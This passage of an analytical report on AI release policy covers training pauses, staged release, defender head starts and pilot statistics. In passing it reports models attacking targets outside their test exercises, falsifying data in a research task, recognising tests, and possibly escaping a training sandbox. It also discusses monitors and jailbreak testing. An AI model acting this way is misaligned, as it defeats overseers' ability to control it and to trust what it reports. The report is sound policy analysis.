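Anthropic planned its delay, while an incident forced OpenAI to stop in September. It is less clear whether OpenAI's two-week pause in August was planned or forced. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Fortune notes that OpenAI's own policy had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. But in its September post, OpenAI said it had paused after the incident to harden its systems.

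A pause is less disruptive when a developer expects its next model to reach a threshold, because it can prepare the safeguards in advance and find other work for the chips. After an incident, the developer has to stop the run wherever it is and then find out what went wrong. OpenAI had to review its research jobs one by one in the summer, whereas Anthropic knew at least five weeks before its announcement that pretraining would start late.

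Holding back a release also has a different effect from holding back a run. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that delaying a release does not slow the growth of capabilities, because the developer can keep building. It says that limits on computing power or research methods do slow it. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it protected users from that model but could still train a more capable one. Its pause eight days earlier slowed its research, but customers kept everything they already had.

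Delaying a release may also shrink a country's lead less than it seems to. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If every American developer held its models back for longer, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

A company acting alone gets much less of this benefit because its rivals' models are still available to learn from. It also loses ground to American competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, far longer than any training pause of known length. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

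### What supporters and critics make of the holds

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes OpenAI's August pause as expensive and admirable. thezvi praised OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and being open about it, and suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top model until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that such restraint might spread because companies become more interested in adopting a responsible practice when it attracts people to work for a competitor. He says Anthropic has seen this happen repeatedly when recruiting. Fortune described similar competition in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be vying to look the most attentive to safety. It added that both were trying not to slow down so much that customers left. This kind of competition rewards pauses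 that the public notices, which aren't necessarily those that reduce the most risk.

Critics reply that the holds were short. Axios wrote in August that neither company was stopping. OpenAI's two pauses halted RL on its newest models for about 25 days in total. The company had warned that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei considers a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants to slow down instead, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely.

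If OpenAI needed only 11 days to make its training environments safe, a longer pause would have added cost with little benefit, unless the company had used the extra time for other safety research. The problem's recurrence in September is therefore a stronger reason to criticize the August pause than how short it was.

Each company also judged for itself when it was ready. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The critic still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe the delay is real, but they must take Anthropic's word for exactly how long it is and whether the work will be good enough to end it.

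thezvi has a similar objection to Amodei's promise to stop. Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't. The promise has little value if the evidence that should trigger it would never reach the people who have to act on it.

80,000 Hours makes the strongest complaint about August, which is that OpenAI released Astra after testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. This fairly describes Apollo's inconclusive finding. But OpenAI also relied on monitoring it had added that could stop unauthorised actions, and on limits on access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Restarting the large RL run is harder to defend on these grounds, because limits on customers do not contain a model during training.

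The critics also disagree about what a company should have to show before it resumes training. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, objects that OpenAI treats RL as something that must continue while the company tries to minimise incidents. He wants a developer to guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems before it starts training. If it can't give that guarantee and still do good RL, he considers that the developer's problem.

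thezvi would accept some interference if the damage stayed well within what OpenAI could pay and OpenAI did pay for it, but sees a very different situation if the damage could be unlimited. OpenAI's restart on 1 October did not meet Heelan's standard, because the company ruled out only routes to the internet that were both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. It might meet thezvi's standard for a model that could do no worse than disrupt a few websites. For a model with Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI would also have to show that an escape could not do more damage than it could pay for.

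## Releasing a model in stages

A developer may have enough evidence to let 50 security companies use a new model but not enough to offer it to everyone. In a staged release, the developer expands access in steps and decides after each one whether to continue. Early users run into problems that the tests missed, and fewer people can misuse the model while the developer fixes those problems. This protects the public only if the developer is prepared to stop partway, so before the first step it has to decide what would make it continue, wait or withdraw the model.

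### How staged release began

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It therefore published the weights of four versions in stages, starting with the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the full model.

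OpenAI used the months between releases to look for problems with the smaller versions it had published. It could delay the larger versions, though it could not take back a version once it was public. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they can limit much more about a release than the model's size.

### What a developer can limit

Developers often release their strongest version first, although they can start with a weaker one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the cheaper, less capable GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Releasing a weaker version first gives limited warning of dangerous abilities, because some may appear only in the stronger one.

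The developer can widen access in steps, from its own staff to hired testers, vetted organisations, paying customers and finally the public. It can also switch off some functions at first, such as running code, browsing the internet or fine-tuning (further training by customers). Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are versions of one model with different safeguards, so the company can offer some abilities to fewer people.

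Limiting how much a model is used keeps the developer's monitoring from falling behind. Suppose staff can review 400 alerts a day and the monitor raises an alert in one conversation in 5,000. The developer should allow at most 2 million conversations a day. Beyond that, some alerts would go unread, and the developer wouldn't know whether the model was safe at that level of use.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can offer hosted access first. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Eleven days may be long enough to discover a faulty filter, but is too short to learn much about misuse that takes months to plan. Publication also gives some users more access than others. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, more than most small organisations have.

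The table gives conditions that a developer could set for each kind of limit.

| What is limited | Move on if | Hold if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the model | Early use of the weaker version reveals no serious unsolved problem | Tests of the stronger version show a new dangerous ability | Real use shows that the model is more dangerous than its safeguards allow for |
| Who has access | The developer has fixed the serious problems that current users found | It can't yet verify the next group or investigate their reports | Outsiders get access and the developer can't shut them out |
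| Functions | Safeguards withstand attacks on the new function | Testers still find ways around them | The function causes serious harm, or the monitor can't stop it in time |
| Amount of use | Staff review every serious alert on time | Unread alerts build up | Abuse continues after the developer closes the accounts involved |
| Hosted access before weights | The model would be acceptably safe with every safeguard removed | The developer is unsure of this | Possible only before publication |

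A developer should not move to the next stage of a release just because a set date has arrived. If it promises wider access after 30 days and the early users have barely tried the model, the developer will have learned almost nothing in that time. For a release that begins with security teams, Commey recommends tying wider access to results such as tested patches and the number of important systems the teams have protected.

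The developer should also avoid lifting two limits at once. If it doubles the number of users and turns on internet browsing on the same day, and abuse then rises, it can't tell which change was responsible.

A developer releasing a model in stages should begin with the forms of access it can interrupt. OpenAI's monitor can pause many of Astra's tasks automatically, but some requests from customers' software carry no identifier that links them together. For these, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the task, so a cautious developer would open that form of access last.

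### The staged releases of 2026

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because it was skilled at attacking software. In April 2026 the company gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes how this group grew and reports that some outsiders gained access to the model between April and June.

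| Date | Model | Who received access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | A dozen founding partners, then about 40 more organisations |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General public |
| From 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with full safeguards | OpenAI's customers |
| From 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow |

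Anthropic staged Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who could use it. OpenAI gave many more people access to Astra but withheld some functions from most of them. Its programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, relaxes some of the safeguards. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access, but each member has to turn on extra account security. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

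In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A proof-of-concept exploit is a program that shows attackers could use a flaw. Defenders need such programs to decide which flaws to repair first, but a criminal could turn one into an attack. For simulated attacks on a client's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue doesn't unlock everything, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

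Given these numbers, vetting members is very important, because a criminal who gets into the programme or steals a member's account gains far more than one who opens an ordinary account. OpenAI also expected the launch safeguards to hinder more legitimate work than it ultimately wants. A staged release lets it loosen the safeguards later, which is much easier than taking abilities away from customers who already depend on them.

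### What outside testers could not establish about Astra

Several groups tested Astra before its release, and their results left important questions open. UK AISI found that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its simulated exercises. It could not tell how far this depended on Astra suspecting a simulation, and was still running experiments on that question when OpenAI published the system card. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave with real ones. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting.

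UK AISI also warned that it had tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour. It found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being prompted to, which is reassuring only about that kind of sabotage.

Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for only two of its three days of testing. In one test, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra recognised tests so often that Apollo could not say how much of this difference came from better alignment. Apollo also could not compare how often the two models recognised tests, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

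Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did when Astra, under their supervision, broke into the official version of a hardened browser after 41 hours of work in total. Without these internal tests, OpenAI would have had a much weaker basis for rating Astra Critical.

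Outsiders can miss weaknesses in the safeguards too. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated searches found additional jailbreaks, which it then worked to block. SecureBio reported that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused. The other 17.1% did not necessarily get dangerous answers. SecureBio had noted when it tested Sol that answers that don't count as refusals can differ greatly in risk.

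Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The open questions about misuse were a good reason to release the advanced cyber functions to a few testers first. But vetting users doesn't resolve the questions UK AISI and Apollo raised, because a model can exceed its instructions even when the customer is honest and has a verified identity. A smaller release would have given Astra fewer opportunities to misbehave, but OpenAI chose to rely mainly on alignment training, with monitoring as a second layer of protection.

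### How long defenders should have a model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a laboratory should let defenders use an AI model before attackers can get it. It treats the release as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory chooses the length of the head start, and then the defender races to fix flaws in a piece of software before the attacker exploits them.

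The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then take nine weeks to install it, a figure based on the average time software companies need to fix a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can also work backwards from a released patch to find the flaw. Each player attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average.

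With Mythos Preview, for example, the attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and, after finding it, a 26% chance each week of writing an exploit. Preparing an attack therefore takes an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or 7.1 weeks. The table uses the estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to compare three release policies. It covers a single flaw and leaves out attacks based on a released patch.

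| Policy | Attacker is ready | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both get Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Neither gets it, so both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Only the defender gets it | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

On average, the patch comes before the attack only when the defender alone has the new model. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both the patch and the attack. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's overall losses hardly change.

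A longer head start protects more people but costs the laboratory more. For a head start of W weeks, the laboratory's payoff is

U(W) = u(W) − cW

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, mainly the damage from attacks counted as a negative number, and c is what the laboratory loses by keeping the model from the public for another week. One unit of damage is what an attacker can do in a week through an unpatched flaw. With two flaws and c at 0.05, the payoff is highest at 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this delay raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units against a loss of 1.2 to the laboratory, for a net gain of 2.28, and attacks become about a fifth less frequent.

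Landolt and colleagues see Project Glasswing as a real example of this strategy. They estimate that moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview raised the weekly chance of writing an exploit from 14% to 26%, but the chance of writing a patch only from 24% to 31%, so a public release would have helped attackers more. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. That is good evidence that a head start can protect people, but it doesn't show that 168 days is the right length. If the head start ended with the general release of Fable 5 in June, defenders had three months at most.

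The length of the best head start depends heavily on the assumptions. With one flaw, it is 12 weeks, half as long as with two. Real programs contain many more flaws, but the calculation is too large to solve with more than three. The cost of delay is also an assumption. The researchers had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which a limited head start was best. At a higher cost, the best head start is shorter.

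Five AI "experts" with different roles, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances of success from test results rather than measuring them directly. When the researchers varied the estimates to reflect the disagreement among the five, giving defenders Mythos Preview first was still best in 95% of cases. But if GPT-5.1 is wrong about what Mythos Preview can do, all five experts probably share the error.

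The defender in the model can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, and the attacker cares only about causing damage. The researchers argue that these simplifications don't change the main result. A more serious simplification is that attackers stay a full generation behind until the head start ends. The model leaves out leaks and competing laboratories, so it doesn't allow for a rival's release ending the head start early. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview shows that even a small programme can leak.

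### Do small improvements need staging?

If a new model is only slightly better than one the public already has, criminals gain little from it, and a staged release mostly delays honest users. Staging also adds less protection if the developer has tested the model thoroughly, left a margin for error and built safeguards that work. On this view, a developer should save staged releases for models that bring a large jump in dangerous abilities.

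Landolt and colleagues' results partly support this. With one flaw, a head start improved the defender's welfare by an average of 1.31 units for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, compared with 2.17 for the step to Mythos Preview. For the smaller step, it brought no gain in at least a tenth of the cases they tried.

But a developer may not know how large the step is until people use the model. Pre-release tests have missed failures before, and the less a developer can trust them, the more cautiously it needs to begin the release. Five models that each seem only slightly more dangerous than the last may also add up to a large jump, so the developer should compare a new model with the last one it released in stages, which may be several versions old.

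Large jumps in capability also still happen. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol did. Staging at least the cyber functions is clearly worthwhile for a model like Astra, but a few days without fine-tuning or long automated tasks may be enough for a minor update.

### Who is left out of a restricted release

The founding partners of Project Glasswing included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies got a powerful tool months before their smaller competitors, who may face the same attackers with fewer staff. A laboratory might also prefer restricted access because, as Commey points out, it protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

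Large companies are still sensible early recipients if their software runs on billions of devices, because one patch can protect many people who never use the model. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports widely used free software, was also among the first partners. But the volunteers who maintain small, essential programs know their code best and are easy to overlook. A developer should choose early users by how many people their patches would protect, and pay for help if those users can't do the work alone. Programmes that accept individuals, as OpenAI's does, also reduce the advantage large organisations have.

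Safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July 2026, it first tried commercial AI models, which refused to analyse the attackers' commands because they looked like an attack. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. Commey suggests that organisations such as hospitals and power companies keep an approved model of their own for emergencies, or that AI companies offer a special mode to responders whose identity they have checked. A criminal might try to abuse that mode, so it would need detailed records and a review after each use.

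Laboratories may restrict access for too long or not long enough. Commey's argument about revenue suggests that they will restrict it for too long. Landolt and colleagues expect the restrictions to end too soon, because the laboratory bears the burden of the delay while other people benefit from the protection. Amodei's admission that Anthropic lost a significant part of its lead by holding back Mythos fits the second view better. A laboratory with no close rival would lose less by waiting.

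### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model makes the public safer only if it delays attackers more than it hampers defenders. A hostile government may steal the model, train a copy on its answers, or use a foreign model that is almost as good, but a small hospital trying to defend itself can do none of these things.

Commey represents this with two rates. If members of a group find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, they wait 1/λ years on average, and the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so releasing the model then would help a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

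The result would reverse if attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Release would then add 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Even when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model can stop less skilled criminals, who have few substitutes and rely on whatever is public. Safeguards on published weights may also deter some of these criminals, although an expert can remove the safeguards.

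The same approach gives the chance that a head start succeeds. Defenders have to put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If they do so at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5, which means defenders need about five months on average. With the 168-day head start from *The Oracle's Gambit*, the chance of success is about 58%. Doubling the head start raises it to 69%, while doubling defenders' speed raises it to 79%. By these numbers, a laboratory should help its partners patch faster before it considers extending the head start.

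If attackers find substitutes quickly, a long head start can be almost useless. When λ is 4 and μ is 0.5, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance, and an unlimited one would barely raise it.

Commey also compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication of the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of combinations, a head start followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not the odds that each policy is right. When Commey allowed more extreme assumptions, permanent control was best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as publication with safeguards. The best policy depends on quantities that nobody has measured, especially how much harm less skilled criminals would do, so the comparison doesn't show that a laboratory should publish its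 weights.

UK AISI provides the best available clue to how long a head start can last. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, as Commey reports. The gap was six to ten months in 2025, so it is shrinking. A head start of 168 days, or five and a half months, would end at about the time attackers could download a comparable model, though they would still need time to learn to use it.

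A laboratory that gives defenders a long head start should therefore review it when circumstances change. Commey lists four reasons for a review: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and defenders' failure to deliver the protection they promised. New foreign weights may justify an earlier release, because withholding the model no longer keeps the ability from attackers. If the defenders are late, the laboratory has to find out why. A few more weeks may be worthwhile if the patches are nearly ready, but if the defenders have hardly used the model, the laboratory should give their places to others who will.

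## How the number of users and buyers changes the decision

Each stage of a release is also a test, and what the developer learns from it depends partly on how many people take part. If more customers are waiting for the next model, delaying its training run is more expensive, but more people could also suffer if the model is faulty.

### What a pilot without failures can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organisations each use a model 1,000 times a day in a 30-day trial, and none of the 3 million uses causes a serious failure. The 3/N limit for small training runs applies here too, so the developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in a million. If the rate were 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent uses would be (1 − 3/N)^N, or about 5%.

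If the public then uses the model 100 million times a day, a rate of one in a million allows 100 serious failures a day. To lower that bound to one a day, the developer would need 300 million uses without a failure, which the same 100 organisations would take more than eight years to provide. A group of 10,000 organisations could provide them in a month, but a pilot that large is close to a general release. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds back to 1934 and cites a 1993 finding that only a very large number of trials can demonstrate a very small failure rate.

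A developer that finds some failures can estimate how many to expect after release by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. For a million similar requests, the estimate would be about 61,000 failures if gibberish counts and zero if only harmful answers count. The developer should define failure before the pilot begins.

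A small pilot is likely to miss answers that a model gives only rarely. If a question draws out dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts have a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while 100,000 attempts are almost certain to. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. They measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one. They then used the ten riskiest questions to estimate how likely the worst question in a much larger set would be to produce one.

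When one forecasting method used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In tests of predicting the risk from the single worst question, it underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method is a useful addition to a pilot, but if a forecast is off by a factor of ten, a developer expecting 100 failures a day could see 1,000. The forecasts also assume that later users will ask the same sorts of questions as the testers.

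The developer also needs to know whether it has seen most of the ways the model can fail. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, calculates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen only once by the total number of failures. If a pilot records 2,000 failures and 60 of them are the only examples of their type, that chance is about 60/2,000, or 3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a tighter upper limit on this chance, which stays valid however often the developer checks it. The paper's experiments sorted failures into 538 types, but they don't closely match how developers test models before release. A developer could use the paper's method to decide whether to extend a pilot, but it doesn't measure how bad a new type of failure would be.

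### Why a real pilot shows less

The 3/N rule assumes that uses are independent, but those in a pilot seldom are. A law firm that uses a model 1,000 times a day may give it much the same task each time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found a similar problem in developers' own reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, so the number of attempts could not be used as the number of independent trials. The paper also warns that a reported failure rate of 0% may not mean there were no failures if the developer doesn't say how many trials it ran or how it rounded.

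If a fault appears only in certain ways of working, and each organisation works in its own way, the pilot provides 100 independent trials, not 3 million. If the pilot produces no failures, the developer can be confident only that fewer than about 3% of organisations would trigger the fault, which could still be 300 out of 10,000 customers. The developer would therefore learn more by adding 100 different organisations than by running the same pilot for another month.

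The organisations in a pilot also differ from later customers. They volunteered, or the developer chose them, so they probably have more technical skill and better security than most. If the developer has checked their identities, few of them will be criminals, and the pilot will reveal little about misuse. The failure rate measured in the pilot may not last, because once one person publishes a jailbreak, thousands of others can use it the same day.

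A customer may not discover for months that the model wrote insecure code or gave a plausible but false answer. If users and monitors catch only a share s of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(sN). If s is 20%, the pilot of 3 million uses is consistent with a failure rate as high as five in a million, or 500 failures a day after the public release.

Tewari argues that telling companies that buy AI to start small is incomplete advice unless what they learn will carry over to the full system. A pilot in which staff check every answer can't show how the model will perform once they stop checking. The developer should ask some participants to use the model as they would after release, on work where a mistake is easy to correct, and pay outside testers to attack it at the same time.

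### Adding buyers to the break-even rule

To include buyers in the break-even rule, let n be their number, a what each loses by waiting and h the harm each faces if the result is bad. As before, p is the chance of a bad result and L the money wasted if the developer has to stop. An early start is then better on average only if

(1 − p)na > p(L + nh)

which gives a break-even probability of

p = na / (na + L + nh)

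Suppose, with invented numbers, that each buyer would lose $20,000 by waiting and would face $60,000 of harm from a faulty model, and that stopping the run would waste $300 million. With 100 buyers, the break-even probability is 2 / 308, or 0.65%, because customers together would gain only $2 million from an early start, which hardly justifies risking $300 million. With 10,000 buyers, it is 200 / 1,100, or 18%, because the gain is a hundred times larger while the wasted money is the same.

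As the number of buyers grows further, L matters less and the break-even chance of a bad result approaches a / (a + h), or 25%. A developer that puts the chance of a bad result at 10% would need at least 2,500 buyers to justify an early start. If it puts the chance at 30%, no number of buyers is enough, because each additional buyer adds more expected harm than benefit.

This version leaves out what the developer loses by waiting. If idle chips would cost it $200 million, the break-even probability is 40% with no buyers, falls to 31% with 10,000, and again approaches 25% as the number of buyers grows. More buyers then make an early start harder to justify, because each buyer stands to lose more, relative to the possible gain, than the developer does. A company therefore has to compare what each customer would gain with what that customer would risk before treating strong demand as a reason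 to go ahead.

### When harm does not keep pace with the number of buyers

Harm may grow faster than the number of buyers if the buyers depend on one another. A faulty update at a software company can damage its customers' systems, and those customers may be using the same model as the company to make repairs. A hospital that loses its system can send patients elsewhere, unless every hospital in the city loses the same system at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm that can spread rapidly "across the value chain", meaning from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their users.

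Harm from the training run itself, such as the damage if the model escapes its sandbox or a thief steals its weights, doesn't depend on how many customers are waiting. The table compares break-even probabilities for the three patterns of harm, with a and L as before. The second column of percentages assumes harm of $6 multiplied by the square of the number of buyers, which gives the same $600 million at 10,000 buyers. The last assumes $1.5 billion of harm, all from training.

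| Buyers | Harm grows in proportion | Harm grows with the square | Harm comes only from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65% | 0.66% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 24% | 3.2% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 0.3% | 92% |

When harm grows with the square of the number of buyers, the break-even probability peaks at 19% with about 7,000 buyers and then falls. New buyers help justify the developer's fixed costs up to that point, but after it the extra harm outweighs what they gain. This supports limiting the number of buyers until the evaluation is finished, even if the developer could serve more.

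When the harm comes from training, more buyers only add pressure to start early. With a million buyers, the rule would favour a run with a 90% chance of a bad result. The run would be just as dangerous to people outside the company as it was with 100 buyers, and those people would gain nothing from the customers' $20,000 each. A limit on the danger of a training run should therefore not depend on how many orders the company has taken.

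### A few large customers or many small ones

A developer with 20 customers can call each of them, explain what the evaluation has not yet settled, and ask whether they would rather wait. It can also ask what they use the model for, which helps it estimate h. A developer with 10,000 customers has to rely on a notice that many won't read, and it may not know that one of them has built a medical service on the model.

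Withdrawing the model is also easier with few customers. The developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, but customers then need a replacement. Suppose it takes an engineer one day to move a customer to an older model. Ten engineers could move 20 customers in two days, but they would need 1,000 working days to move 10,000.

A developer with few customers may depend heavily on one of them. If a customer that provides half the revenue pushes for an early launch, the developer may find it hard to refuse. A customer can also push for a later launch. For example, a bank that answers to its own regulator may refuse a model whose evaluation is incomplete. The developer should find out which kind of pressure it faces before it promises a date.

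Buyers can split fixed costs, as the F-35 fighter's partner countries did. If evaluation and monitoring cost $40 million, each customer's share is $2 million with 20 customers and $4,000 with 10,000. A developer with a large market can therefore afford more thorough testing, although competition may tempt it to lower its prices instead.

Having many buyers also protects the developer if one of them cancels. Suppose the developer earns $300 million a year from 10,000 equal customers, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving. The developer will probably lose between 450 and 550 customers and about $15 million. If all the money came from one customer with the same chance of leaving, the average loss would also be $15 million, but the developer would have a 5% chance of losing the full $300 million.

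If a developer's 10,000 customers all use the same model, a safety finding affects them all at once. A 5% chance that the evaluation forces the developer to withdraw the model is therefore a 5% chance of losing all sales of it, just as it would be with one customer. Sales forecasts can understate this risk if they assume that each contract is lost or kept independently of the others.

Insurers have a similar problem, since one fault could lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) mentions that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, and this risk may be one reason. A developer can reduce its exposure by keeping some customers on an older model or keeping that model ready as a fallback for everyone. This helps only if the two models don't share the fault, and a newer model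 trained on the older one's data or grades may well have inherited it.

### Can developers learn about harm only through use?

Economists disagree about whether the chance to learn is a reason to adopt AI more slowly or more quickly. Sam Altman has argued for adopting it more quickly. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, he said the only way to deal appropriately with the risks is to "ship product and learn".

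*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) favours gradual adoption. In its model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen, so it is best to start with the industries where the possible damage is smallest and add the others later.

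In the numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster happens after 20 years on average, and half the industries that use the technology can't stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one ever happening has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Faster improvement slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. It also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less.

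The result assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

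An invented example shows how much this changes. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. With nothing to learn, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals any harm and society can then stop, the expected gain is 1 − 4µ + (1 − µ), where µ is the chance of harm. This is positive up to 40%, so society should accept an expected loss at first in order to learn. (The manuscript's printed thresholds contain algebra slips, so the figures here come from its payoff equations.)

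If society can't reverse adoption, the chance to learn makes optimists adopt less at first and some pessimists adopt more. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, society would adopt AI fully if it could learn nothing, but should adopt only 67% of it in the first period if it can learn. With a 27% chance of harm, it would adopt none if it could learn nothing, but should adopt 45% in the first period to find out more.

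Whether laboratory tests or real use is the more realistic way to learn about a harm depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well when real use resembles the test, as with many medicines, but thinks they work less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. In a laboratory, a developer can measure much of a model's ability to find software flaws, but would have more trouble predicting how an AI tutor will affect students over several years. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives education, misinformation and job losses as examples of effects that are hard to assess before AI is on the market.

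Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles allow for a middle course. In their model, a trial with µ₁ users reveals useful information with probability

π = (µ₁ / κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that would make discovery certain and α is less than 1. Because of the exponent, the first users teach the developer more than later ones. If α is 0.25, for example, a trial with 1% of κ has a 32% chance of producing the information, while a trial ten times as large has a 56% chance. In Gans's model 1% of the users would give a 1% chance. That is why, when society can reverse adoption, his model favours either full adoption or none, while theirs often favours a small trial.

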